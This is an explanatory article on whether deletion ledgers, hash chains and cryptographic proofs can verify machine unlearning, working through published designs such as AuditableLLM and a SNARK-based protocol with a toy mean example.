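# Deletion ledgers and the verification of machine unlearning

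## What a deletion ledger records and what unlearning means

A deletion ledger is an append-only record of requests to delete personal data and of what the company holding the data says it did about each one. Cryptography links the entries so that nobody can change an old one unnoticed. Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer depends on particular training data. Both are relevant when someone asks a company to delete data it has already used to train a model. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people a right to erasure in some circumstances, and researchers have proposed ledgers to help companies show that they complied. The requester asks for the deletion, the provider trains and runs the model and answers the request, and the auditor checks the provider's account. The auditor may be the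 requester, a regulator or an outsider.

### From the request to the model in service

Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude can let the company train on their chats. If they later delete one, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it disappears from their history at once and from the company's storage within 30 days, and Anthropic will not train future models on it. The chat stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained, so the user may still be talking to a model that learned from it after the 30 days have passed. LinkedIn's policy is similar. Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) quotes the company's support document: "Opting out does not affect training that has already taken place."

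People whose details reached the training data from the public web have a harder time. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, they must send the details concerned, links to chats in which those details appeared, reasons for removal and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. If the request succeeds, OpenAI promises only to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses. The data can also be hard to find. Anthropic explains that it does not link personal data in its web training material to individuals, which limits what it can find when someone makes a request. *OriginBlame* (2026), which describes a system for tracking the author of each training record, calls locating the data a prerequisite that unlearning research has overlooked. By its measurements, providers that can only delete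 whole datasets remove ten to a hundred times more than they need to.

If the provider in the deleted chat example keeps a ledger, its server first checks that the deletion request comes from the account holder. The server then computes a short fingerprint of the request, writes an entry with the fingerprint and the time, and sends back a receipt. A storage job erases the chat. If the provider also practises unlearning, its engineers find the chat in the training data, run an unlearning procedure on the model, write a second entry with a fingerprint of the new model, and put that model into service. The erasing, searching and retraining all happen outside the ledger, so its two entries don't show that any of them was done.

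### Hashes, chains, logs and commitments

The fingerprint is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The hash function must also be collision resistant. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) defines this to mean that no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding two different inputs with the same hash. An auditor who kept a file's hash can therefore tell whether a file that turns up a year later is the same one.

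In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, a logging system for updates to language models, compute the state of the chain after entry $t$ as

$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(\mu_t \,\|\, h_{\Delta\theta_t} \,\|\, \tau_t)\big)$$

Here $H$ is SHA-256, the double bar joins strings end to end, $\mu_t$ describes the operation, $h_{\Delta\theta_t}$ is the hash of the change in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), $\tau_t$ is the time, and $h_{t-1}$ is the state of the chain before this entry. If somebody rewrites the third entry in a log of ten, $h_3$ changes, and so does every later value up to $h_{10}$. Whoever rewrote the entry can quickly recompute those values so that the chain looks valid. An auditor can therefore detect the rewrite only by comparing the chain with a recent value, such as the original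 $h_{10}$, that somebody outside the provider kept.

The operator of an append-only log can add entries but cannot remove or change old ones unnoticed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a 2026 internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a service that records signed statements in such a log and returns a receipt for each. Public logs of this sort rely on inclusion proofs, which show that an entry is in the log, and consistency proofs, which show that a later version only adds to an earlier one. Without these checks, an operator could show the requester one version of the log and the regulator another, which is called a split view. Birkholz and colleagues aptly compare registration to notarization, since a notary confirms that a person signed a document but does not vouch for its contents. A false statement stays in the log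 with its author's signature on it, and they note that transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but does not prevent them.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a dataset or model without revealing it. One example is the hash of a file with some random characters mixed in. Without the random characters, anyone could recover a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible phone number. A provider that commits to its training set in January cannot later pass off a different set as the January one. The commitment does not prove that the provider actually trained on that set.

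Designs differ in what an entry contains. Most would include a request identifier, a time, a hash of the request and a status such as "received" or "completed". Li and colleagues record an operation identifier, a description of the update and the reason for it, the hash of the weight change, the previous hash and the time. They can add a digest of the request and the requester's signature, which stops the requester from later denying having sent it. *Blockchain-enabled Trustworthy Federated Unlearning* (2024) puts requests and hashes of models on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and stores the models elsewhere. *Federated TrustChain* (2024) puts the updated weights on the blockchain too, and gives the sender a transaction number that it accurately calls "proof of submission".

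### Why deleting a record leaves the model as it was

Training uses data to produce a model's weights. The trained model then runs on those weights without going back to the data, so erasing a file after training does not change them. According to *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), when a company has adapted a language model with its own records, deleting a source record prevents its future use but does not establish whether the existing model still reflects it.

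For example, suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and the model is their mean, which is 10. The person who contributed 30 asks for deletion, and the provider removes 30 from its database. The model is still 10. To get the model it would have had without that person's data, the provider must compute the mean of the remaining four numbers, which is 5. The ledger entry "30 deleted" is the same whether or not the provider recomputes the mean.

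Adding hashes of the model before and after deletion provides only limited evidence of unlearning. Two different hashes show that the model changed, but not that it changed correctly. A provider that moved it from 10 to 9 would also have two different hashes. Equal hashes don't prove that the provider ignored the request, either. If the requester's number had been 5, the mean would have been 5 with or without it, and an honest provider would have logged the same hash twice. Similarly, a real model's parameters can be identical whether or not a given record was in the training data, which Eisenhofer and colleagues cite as a reason not to rely on inspecting the model.

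Recomputing the mean is exact unlearning. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, give the general definition. Write $A$ for the training algorithm, $D$ for the data and $D_f$ for the part to forget. Unlearning is exact if the new model $w'$ follows the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on what is left:

$$w' \sim A(D \setminus D_f)$$

The definition uses a distribution because training usually involves chance, such as random starting weights and data order, so two runs on the same data rarely give identical weights. Exact unlearning does not always require retraining from scratch. A provider that kept the sum (50) and the count (5) could subtract 30 from the sum and 1 from the count, then divide 20 by 4 to get the new average. Xue and colleagues describe a method by Cao and colleagues that does the same for learning algorithms that depend on the data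 only through a few sums. Another method splits the data into separate parts, trains a sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-model whose part held the deleted record. Large language models cannot be computed from a few sums, and retraining them is expensive.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to bring the model's weights or behaviour close to those of the retrained model. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe one common technique, in which the provider reverses the training step to raise the model's error on a record instead of lowering it. For the mean, with half the squared distance as the error and a step size of 0.2, one reverse step away from 30 takes the model from 10 to 6, close to the retrained model's value of 5. A second step takes it to 1.2, well past the target, and the procedure has no rule for when to stop. Researchers have proved bounds on the remaining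 difference for some methods, a guarantee known as certified removal, but many methods have no such guarantee.

A provider may also leave the weights alone and filter the model's outputs. In the toy case, it would keep 10 in its files and display 5 to anyone who asked. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which targets the influence of data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which targets outputs, and warns that treating them as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. Suppression can be more practical. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, points out that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard at scale and can make the model worse.

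### Seven claims in one sentence

"Your data has been unlearned" can thus mean a good many things. It helps to split the sentence into seven claims.

1. **The requester made the request and the provider received it.** A signed receipt is good evidence of this.
2. **Nobody has altered the ledger entry, and everyone sees the same one.** Hash chains and append-only logs exist for this purpose.
3. **The provider deleted its stored copies.** Even a truthful answer can have exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, cleared chats leave its systems within 30 days unless the company has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons.
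4. **The provider ran an agreed unlearning procedure on the model trained on that data.** It may have run nothing, or run the right procedure on the wrong record. Removing 8 in place of 30 gives a mean of 10.5.
5. **That procedure removes the data's influence to a stated degree.** A provider that faithfully takes one reverse step from 10 to 6 has undone four-fifths of the effect of 30.
6. **The model now in service is the result.** A provider could compute 5, log its hash, and go on serving 10.
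7. **The data has not come back since.** If 30 turns up again in next year's data collection, retraining on all five numbers gives 10 again.

The last claim is easy to forget because it concerns what happens after the deletion request has been handled. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore insist that verification must cover every later update to the model. They don't solve the case where a provider puts the same data back under another user's name. An auditor could hardly tell this from an honest user who happens to have similar data.

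The claim about influence (5) also involves several questions. Gulati and Wunder ask, among other things, whether the released model still treats the record differently from one it was never trained on, whether comparing the old and new models reveals which records the provider deleted, and whether the model still works on everything else. A badly damaged model may show no trace of the record because it has lost so much else.

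A deletion certificate that lists what it does not cover is more useful than one that only reads "deleted". *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026) is about a memory that a model uses alongside its weights. For the deletion of active entries from that memory, it lists "deletion from weights" as not covered.

### What the provider might do, and three views of the evidence

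How far an auditor can trust a ledger entry depends on what the auditor assumes about the provider. An honest-but-curious provider carries out the prescribed steps. Li and colleagues assume a version of this in which the provider trains and unlearns correctly but may later try to hide or rewrite the record. Under that assumption, their hash chain makes the ledger reliable, because the entries were true when the provider wrote them and any later changes can be detected. In the toy case, "30 deleted, mean recomputed" is then good evidence that the mean is 5.

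A malicious provider may depart from the steps in any way, including by skipping the unlearning and logging it anyway, so an entry such as "30 deleted, mean recomputed" shows only what the provider claimed and when. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a provider could train a model offline and then fabricate an entire log consistent with it, and that their system does not aim to rule this out. Eisenhofer and colleagues assume a malicious provider, which may want to avoid unlearning because it uses computing power and can make the model less accurate. Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026), in *FHorgEt*, also consider it too strong to assume an honest server, because nothing stops a server from falsely claiming to have unlearned.

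The literature contains three views of what an auditor should ask for. Zuo, Wang and colleagues consider the ledger enough. They write in *Federated Learning with Blockchain-Enhanced Machine Unlearning* (2024) that a blockchain provides "an audit trail that confirms the accurate execution of unlearning requests". The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) similarly says that a ledger of unlearning events lets operators publicly prove that they honored requests. Eisenhofer and colleagues want a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed procedure on the stated model and data. This proof can be zero-knowledge, meaning that it keeps the provider's private inputs hidden. Gulati and Wunder want the auditor to test the model itself, with a method first tried on a model retrained without the data.

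## The view that a ledger can verify unlearning

Without a ledger, someone who asks for deletion usually has only the provider's word that it acted on the request. Zuo and colleagues write that users "must blindly believe that the server has executed the unlearning oracle", meaning the unlearning procedure. They propose recording every request, and every action taken on it, in a ledger that nobody can change afterwards.

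### What a fixed record is good for

Suppose a user asks for deletion on 3 March, hears nothing, and complains to a regulator in June. The provider might reply that no request ever arrived, or that it arrived on 28 May and the deadline has not passed. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, note that the GDPR normally gives a company one month to act, with up to two more in complex cases. A signed receipt dated 3 March would disprove both replies. The provider also cannot remove the entry from the ledger without detection if somebody outside the company has kept a later value of the hash chain.

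All of this depends on the request getting into the ledger. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a provider may omit, delay or ignore requests. A receipt helps here too, because a user who doesn't get one knows immediately that something is wrong. Better still, users could write their requests into the ledger themselves.

A ledger can be useful even when some of its entries are false. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an append-only record from which an investigator can reconstruct "what changed, when, and who authorized it". A provider that logs "unlearning completed, 20 March" has made a specific claim. If an inspector later finds that no such job ran on its machines, the provider can't say that it had claimed something vaguer. How much this deters a provider from making false entries depends on how likely anyone is to discover them by other means.

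A hash chain also has practical advantages. It works the same way whether the provider retrains the model or adjusts its weights, so engineers can add one to any unlearning method. It also adds little overhead. Li and colleagues chose one for their AuditableLLM system largely because cryptographic proofs of training still require heavy computation and work only for fairly small models. Blockchains need more resources than a plain hash chain because many computers must store the record and agree on each entry, and Nguyen and colleagues rate their overhead as high.

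### Blockchains in federated learning

Most ledger designs for unlearning come from federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the change in weights, called an update, to a server. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model. Hospitals that train a model together, for example, may not trust one another or the server, so they may want a shared record. Each hospital can keep a copy, which makes the record hard for any one of them to rewrite. Many of these designs use smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and carry out agreed rules automatically.

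*Blockchain-enabled Trustworthy Federated Unlearning* lets a client check the server's calculations. Clients record hashes of their updates on the blockchain, the server records a hash of each average, and the updates themselves are kept in shared storage. A client that wants to leave posts its request on the blockchain, and the server averages the remaining clients' updates. The departing client can fetch those updates, check them against their hashes and repeat the calculation. If the updates were the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the client that sent 30 would average the other four, get 5, and compare the hash of 5 with the one the server recorded. If the server had included 30 in its average, the hashes would not match.

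Repeating the calculation is real verification, and the ledger's role is to ensure that everyone starts from the same numbers. But the check covers only one step. In the paper's formula, the server adds the new average to the existing shared model, which the departing client's earlier updates helped to shape. Further rounds of retraining are supposed to gradually remove that influence, but the client's check does not measure how much of it remains.

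The stored updates are another problem, because somebody could feed the departed client's update back into training. The paper's answer is a chameleon hash, a hash with a secret key whose holder can replace the input without changing the output. For an update $U$ and a random number $r$, the hash is

$$g^{U} h^{r} \bmod p, \qquad h = g^{x}$$

where $p$ is a large prime, $g$ is a public number and $x$ is the client's secret key. Since $h$ is $g^x$, the result depends only on the sum $U + xr$. A client that knows $x$ can pick any replacement for $U$ and then choose a new $r$ that keeps the sum the same. With $x = 2$, $U = 30$ and $r = 5$, the sum is 40. Replacing $U$ with 4 and $r$ with 18 gives 40 again. (The real scheme uses far larger numbers and works with remainders.) The client can therefore overwrite its stored update with noise while the chain stays valid. But the hash then no longer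 fixes the file. An auditor who later asks what the client contributed will find noise that passes the check.

In *BlockFUL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this conflict between permanence and deletion, writing that recording models on a blockchain "stops the models from being rectified". They use two chains. The live chain holds the current models, and an elected committee can edit it with a chameleon hash key. The archive chain keeps all the old models. Participants build new models on top of earlier ones, so unlearning has to be applied to every model descended from the affected one. In their image-recognition experiments, retraining brought accuracy on the deleted category close to zero and left 94.71% on the rest. A quicker method that reverses training steps left 1.67% on the deleted category and 77.67% on the rest on one network.

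The archive chain still holds the models from before the unlearning, including whatever they learned from the deleted data. Liu and colleagues assume that participants follow the rules, which allow them to see only the live chain. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* warns that operators of editable chains must protect the editing key and limit what they write on the chain so that it doesn't reveal who asked for deletion.

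Zuo and colleagues' audit trail shows only that an authorised client requested unlearning and that an agent uploaded a model, although they say it confirms accurate execution. In their design, clients send in updates during training, and a smart contract adds noise for privacy before publishing them. The agent combines the updates and uploads each new shared model. When a client requests unlearning, the contract checks the client's login token and finds the training round just before that client's first upload. The agent then produces a new model to the contract's requirements and uploads it, and the other clients continue training from there. The procedure sets "Unlearning" to true after checking only the login token. Earlier models are on the chain, so another participant could in principle check that the agent went back to the right one, but the procedure doesn't include that step.

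A month later, the same group added a test in *Federated TrustChain*. The client does the unlearning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The client sends the result to a smart contract, which measures the new model's error and accuracy on a validation dataset. The contract records the weights and issues the "proof of submission" only if the results meet criteria set in advance. An entry on this chain is therefore better evidence than a bare claim, as long as the test is good.

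The experiments give some reason to doubt that. With GPT-2, an early language model, unlearning cut accuracy on film reviews from 99.15% to 0.70%, and on Twitter posts from 85.32% to 8.27%. Retraining from scratch gave 0.65% and 8.08%, and the paper counts the closeness as success. But the film reviews have only two labels, positive and negative, so guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scores 0.70% is wrong almost every time, which a model that had never seen the reviews should not be. It is also unclear why retraining would produce such a score. A contract that rewarded the lowest accuracy could approve models that still carry a clear trace of the deleted reviews, in the form of reliably wrong answers.

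The group then adapted the design for competing organisations. In *Large Language Model Federated Learning with Blockchain and Unlearning for Cross-Organizational Collaboration* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each large organisation trains on a private chain and sends only its combined model to a public one. The contract runs a similar test and issues a similar transaction number. This protects business secrets, but outsiders cannot see the training inside an organisation.

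By 2025 some designers were giving the blockchain a smaller role. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their framework, VeriFUL, with hospitals that train a cancer treatment model together. The provider and one or two of the clients would run a blockchain open only to approved members. They would record signed entries for each request, who will do the unlearning, the chosen algorithm and its settings, hashes of the model at different stages, the results of any checks, and disputes. The files themselves would be encrypted and stored elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reaching agreement through practical Byzantine fault tolerance, a protocol that needs four computers to tolerate one dishonest one, so a group of two or three could not tolerate any.

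VeriFUL separates completeness, which means that the data's influence is gone, from correctness, which means that the procedure ran as prescribed. Its text says that ledger auditing "primarily strengthens correctness and reversibility", but its comparison of methods says that such auditing does not guarantee correctness. The two statements are compatible if the ledger only helps someone else check the procedure, by establishing which files they should look at. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly combine the ledger with cryptographic proofs and tests of the model. Reversibility means that a requester can change their mind and have the data's influence restored. This requires somebody to keep what is needed to restore it, such as a copy of the old model, which many people who ask for deletion would not expect.

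### How AuditableLLM's log works

Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *BlockFUL*, designed AuditableLLM for a company that trains its own model and has no group of hospitals to keep copies of its ledger. The company keeps a hash chain on its own storage and adds a record for every update to the model, whether it teaches the model something or removes something. An auditor then checks this log.

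1. Start from a known chain value $\hat h_0$, either the agreed first value or one saved from an earlier audit.
2. Read the next record and compare its "previous value" field with the value just computed. If they differ, reject the log.
3. If the models from before and after the update are available, subtract one from the other, hash the difference and compare it with the record. If they differ, reject the log.
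4. Compute the next chain value from the previous one, the description of the operation $\mu_t$, the hash of the weight change and the time, using the chaining formula given earlier.
5. Go back to step 2 until no records are left, then accept the log.

The auditor computes a final chain value but doesn't compare it with anything. A provider could therefore delete the last ten records, or rewrite an old one and recompute the later hashes, and the log would still pass. The certificate that the auditor signs after a successful audit already includes the current chain value. If the auditor used that value as a checkpoint at the next visit, the provider could change only the records added since the previous audit. Frequent audits, or a chain value published every day, would leave fewer records open to change.

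A smaller gap is that the formula omits the record's identifier, which may show whose request it was in a system with many customers. Somebody could therefore reassign a request to a different customer without breaking the chain, unless the description $\mu_t$ repeats the identifier, as another passage of the paper suggests it does.

Step 3 is the only one that connects the log to a model, and the auditor will normally skip it. Li and colleagues say that the auditor "never accesses proprietary model weights or raw data", and present this as an advantage because the provider can be audited without revealing its secrets. Without the weights, an auditor can establish that the log is internally consistent, but not that its hashes came from any real model.

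Even with the weights, step 3 establishes only that the provider made the logged change. A tiny change to a single weight would pass if the provider had logged it as unlearning.

AuditableLLM also provides for tests of the model's behaviour, including whether it has forgotten what it should. In a full audit, the auditor issues a certificate only if the model passes these tests as well, and any evidence that it has forgotten something comes from them. A lighter audit skips them.

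The requester's optional signature on a deletion request protects the provider. A requester whose provider denies having received anything needs the provider's signature instead.

### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested the system on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion weights. They trained the model with LoRA on a single consumer graphics card. The data came from MovieLens-small, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 610 users. The model had to predict how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a film.

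Logging slowed training by only 5.7%, adding 3.4 milliseconds to each step, so that 1,000 steps took 63.0 seconds instead of 59.6. Each record took up 611 bytes, and checking 1,000 records took about 0.04 seconds. Hashing accounted for 97.1% of the extra training time. LoRA produces small weight changes, so hashing a change to all the weights of a large model would take longer.

The team also tampered with a log of 1,000 records by deleting a record, reordering records or corrupting a hash. The auditor's program caught the tampering in all 20 trials of each kind. The trials didn't include a more careful forger, who would recompute the later hashes after changing the log.

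The log had almost no effect on the model's usefulness. Accuracy after ordinary training was 55.39% without the log and 55.24% with it. The paper's abstract says that accuracy and macro-F1, a score that gives each star rating equal weight, both fell by less than 0.2%, but macro-F1 fell by 0.28 percentage points. This discrepancy hardly matters, because hashing the weights doesn't change them, so the differences probably come from chance variation between runs.

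In the unlearning experiment, the team marked 10% of the training ratings for deletion and compared four models. One was trained on all the ratings, and another was trained from scratch without the deleted ones. The team produced the other two from the full model with an approximate method that estimates how the LoRA weights would have differed without the deleted ratings, once with the log running and once without. The team also ran a membership inference test, which uses the model's error on a rating to predict whether the rating was in its training data. In the last column below, 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing, and 1 means it perfectly separates deleted ratings from ratings the model never saw.

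| Model | Accuracy on kept ratings | Accuracy on deleted ratings | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 55.12% | 52.79% | 0.66 |
| Retrained without the deleted ratings | 49.25% | 23.86% | 0.54 |
| Unlearned, no log | 48.13% | 24.35% | 0.59 |
| Unlearned, with log | 48.07% | 24.43% | 0.59 |

The last two rows are almost identical, so the log did not interfere with unlearning, which is what the experiment was testing. The unlearned models have almost the same accuracy on the deleted ratings as the retrained one. However, the membership inference test still detects a trace of those ratings, since unlearning moved its score only a little over halfway from 0.66 to 0.54. The log for this run was valid, but it would also have been valid if the method had removed nothing.

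The retrained model's accuracy on the deleted ratings, given in the table as 23.86%, is oddly low. These ratings were a random sample of the training data, so to the retrained model they were ordinary unseen ratings. In the earlier experiment, a model trained in much the same way got about 55% of unseen ratings right. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. It doesn't affect the comparison between the runs with and without the log, but it makes 24% a doubtful target for successful forgetting.

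### What survives if the provider may lie

These results come from a provider that did run the unlearning. AuditableLLM assumes that it did, because it assumes an honest-but-curious provider. This assumption is common in the literature. *TrustErase* (2026), which describes a different audit protocol, calls its providers "honest-but-verifiable". The assumption is strange for a system meant to verify unlearning, because the requester wants to know whether the provider did the unlearning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their log cannot rule out a wholly invented history.

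The table below applies the seven claims in "your data has been unlearned" to a ledger of this kind, first with a provider that follows the prescribed steps and then with one that may do anything.

| Claim | Provider follows the steps | Provider may lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The provider received the request | Supported | Supported if the requester has a signed receipt or wrote the entry |
| 2. The entry is unaltered and the same for everyone | Supported if outsiders keep chain values and compare them | Supported on the same condition |
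| 3. The provider deleted its stored copies | Supported only if it logs storage deletions as well as model updates | Not supported |
| 4. The provider ran the agreed procedure | Supported | Not supported |
| 5. The procedure removed the data's influence | Depends on the procedure | Not supported |
| 6. The model in service is the result | Supported if it logs every release | Not supported |
| 7. The data has not come back | Supported if it logs the data used in later training | Not supported |

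The ledger does well on the first two claims without requiring trust in the provider. For the rest, it contains only what the provider wrote. This can fairly be called verification of the record, but calling it verification of unlearning, as Zuo and colleagues do, requires assuming that the provider is honest about the part that matters most.

Li and colleagues reply that they never meant the log to work alone. They describe it as a "lightweight accountability substrate" and say that providers can add stronger evidence when the stakes require it, such as trusted time-stamping, secure hardware, and cryptographic proofs of training or unlearning. Trusted time-stamping prevents a provider from backdating entries, but a false entry can still be time-stamped. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can provide evidence about the computation itself, so they bear on the fourth claim.

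The reply is good but incomplete. A proof that a provider ran an unlearning procedure has to specify which model and data it ran on, and a log can commit the provider to both in advance. Xue and colleagues describe a method that combines hash chains with succinct cryptographic proofs in this way. But AuditableLLM's basic record, which commits to each change to the weights, would also need to commit to the training data before and after deletion to support such a proof.

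*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a more detailed log, which records the training examples used in each small step, their order, and the settings needed to repeat the step. The provider can then remove the deleted examples and replay the run. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, replay gave exactly the weights that the same run would have produced with those examples left out. An auditor with the data, the log and the same hardware and software could repeat the replay and compare the hash of the result with the provider's. Replay can take a lot of computation, because deletion requests scattered across the training data force the provider to repeat nearly the whole run. The provider may also refuse to show the auditor the data, and other users may not want it shown.

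## The view that only a proof of the procedure will do

An auditor who replays a training run needs the data and a lot of computing power. The auditor would not need the data if the provider gave a cryptographic proof that it ran the right procedure. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the only claim about unlearning that anyone can audit is that the provider used a particular algorithm.

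Thudi and colleagues start from the fact that different training sets can produce identical weights. They compare a model to a Lego castle built from borrowed blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants theirs back, the builder could return the other friend's spare block and leave the castle alone, and nobody could tell by looking at it. They argue that unlearning must therefore be defined by how the provider arrived at the weights. If it were defined by how close the weights are to those of a retrained model, a model could meet the definition without anyone changing it. They point to differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding noise to calculations, as another case where the guarantee applies to the algorithm rather than to any one output.

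The provider must therefore show that the procedure can remove a record's effect, and give evidence that it carried the procedure out correctly. For this evidence, Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computation, which lets one party prove to another that it did a calculation correctly.

This view overstates the need for a proof of the procedure. If a model recites a deleted phone number that appeared nowhere else in its training data, an auditor has strong evidence against the provider without such a proof. But the view is right that finding no visible trace of the record in a model does not prove that the provider did anything.

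### Why one proof is not enough

Eisenhofer and colleagues, who include one of Thudi's co-authors, turned the recommendation into a working protocol. They began by ruling out three simpler schemes.

The provider could hand over the new model, the training data and the random settings, and let the requester retrain the model and compare the results. This would expose everyone else's data. It also wouldn't prove that the new model was trained without the requester's data, because a provider can sometimes find other data that would produce the same weights, which is known as forging.

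Alternatively, the provider could prove that it ran the unlearning algorithm on a model. But the proof would not establish where that model came from. A provider could train one model on the requester's data, run the unlearning algorithm on another, and still produce a valid proof.

The provider could also prove its training runs. Even then, it could delete a record in March, prove the deletion, add the record back in April, and prove the April training run too. Every proof would be valid, but the record would be back in the model. The requester therefore needs proofs of both training and unlearning, linked so that the provider cannot add a deleted record back.

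### The protocol step by step

The provider and its users first agree on three functions. One sets up the model ($f_I$), one updates it when data arrive ($f_T$), and one updates it when somebody asks for deletion ($f_U$). The protocol then runs in rounds. In each round $i$ the provider publishes a commitment made of four hashes:

$$com_i = (h_{st,i},\; h_{m,i},\; h_{D,i},\; h_{U,i})$$

Here $h_m$ is the hash of the model, $h_D$ the hash of the list of training records, and $h_U$ the hash of the list of all records deleted so far. The hash $h_{st}$ covers any data the functions carry from one round to the next, such as the stored training data if the method is retraining. Each record includes an identifier for the user who sent it.

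Suppose again that the model is a mean and that five users send the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30.

1. **Setup.** The provider commits to a starting model and two empty lists, and proves that $f_I$ produced the model.
2. **Proof of training.** The provider adds the five records to the training list, computes the mean, 10, and publishes a new commitment. It proves that $f_T$ gave this model, that none of the new records is on the deleted list, and that the deleted list has not changed.
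3. **Proof of unlearning.** User 5 asks for the deletion of 30. The provider runs $f_U$, which gives 5, and moves the record (user 5, 30) from the training list to the deleted list. It publishes another commitment and proves that it made exactly these changes.
4. **Proof of absence.** The provider sends user 5 a short proof that the record is on the deleted list. The other proofs establish that the two lists never overlap, so the record cannot be on the training list.
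5. **Proofs for later updates.** When a sixth user sends the number 10, the mean becomes 6, and the provider must prove this update in the same way. It cannot produce a valid proof for an update that puts (user 5, 30) back.

The deleted list is a hash chain. When user $u$ has record $d$ deleted, the new value is, in essence,

$$h_{U,i} = H\big(h_{U,i-1} \,\|\, H(u,d)\big)$$

The chain makes the list append-only. User 5 can check that the record is on the list by computing the chain onwards from that record and comparing the result with the published $h_U$. But the chain alone would have the same weakness as any other ledger, because the provider could write (user 5, 30) on the deleted list and keep training on that record.

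The SNARK closes this gap. The provider first writes the unlearning computation as a circuit, which is a fixed set of equations. The hashes go in as public inputs, while the data and the model stay private. The circuit then makes four checks:

- The private training list has the hash $h_D$ from the previous round.
- Taking the deleted records off that list, and adding them to the deleted list, gives the new $h_D$ and $h_U$.
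- The private stored state has the hash $h_{st}$ from the previous round.
- Running $f_U$ on that state and the deleted records gives a new state and model with the published hashes.

If the provider had moved the model from 10 to 9, the last check would fail, and the provider could not produce a proof. Users see only hashes and proofs, so they learn nothing about one another's data, as long as the records are hard to guess.

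Unlike an ordinary ledger, a log of these commitments and proofs supports claims about the model. Each new entry needs a proof that the committed model came from the agreed computation, and anyone can check that proof years later.

The log can also help users detect cheating that the proofs miss. A dishonest provider could present a split view, showing one history to user 5 and another to everybody else, with valid proofs in both. The protocol has no step for comparing the histories. Users could catch this if the provider had to publish every commitment in one log and they compared what they saw.

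Other systems also separate committing from auditing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptography and AI, describes a design called ZkAudit. The provider first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can ask questions later, which could include whether a certain record was in the dataset.

### The security definition

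Eisenhofer and colleagues define security with a game in which an adversary $\mathcal{A}$ plays the provider and may cheat in any way an efficient program can. The adversary outputs commitments and proofs for rounds 0 to $\ell$ and names a record $(u,d)$ that it supposedly deleted in round $k$.

The auditor sees only hashes, so the definition needs a way to say which data the provider really used. For this it has a second algorithm, the extractor $\mathcal{E}$, which receives the same inputs and random choices as the adversary and outputs the datasets $D_0, \dots, D_\ell$ behind the commitments. The extractor exists only for the purposes of the definition, and nobody runs it in practice. The adversary wins if:

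- each dataset $D_i$ matches its commitment,
- every proof passes,
- the record left the dataset in round $k$, so $(u,d) \in D_{k-1} \setminus D_k$, and
- the record is in the final dataset, so $(u,d) \in D_\ell$ with $k < \ell$.

The protocol is secure if for every efficient adversary there is an extractor such that

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{GameUnlearn}_{\mathcal{A},\mathcal{E}}(1^\lambda) \Rightarrow 1\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

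The left side is the probability that the adversary wins. The security parameter $\lambda$ sets how strong the cryptography is, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$.

In outline, the proof that the protocol meets this definition runs as follows. If the proof of absence passed in round $k$, the record was on the deleted list by then. That list only grows, so the record is still on it in round $\ell$. The proofs also show that the training list and the deleted list share no entries. The record can therefore be in $D_\ell$ only if the adversary faked a SNARK proof or found two inputs with the same hash. The theorem assumes a secure SNARK and a collision-resistant hash function, so an efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of doing either.

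The definition covers whether a record is on a list, not the record's influence on the weights. The theorem holds for any choice of functions, including a useless $f_U$ that takes 30 off the list and leaves the model at 10. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave it to the parties to agree on a sensible function, much as a browser and a website must agree on a strong cipher before they exchange secrets. Determining whether a particular unlearning procedure works requires experiments and a different kind of mathematics.

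### What the experiments measured

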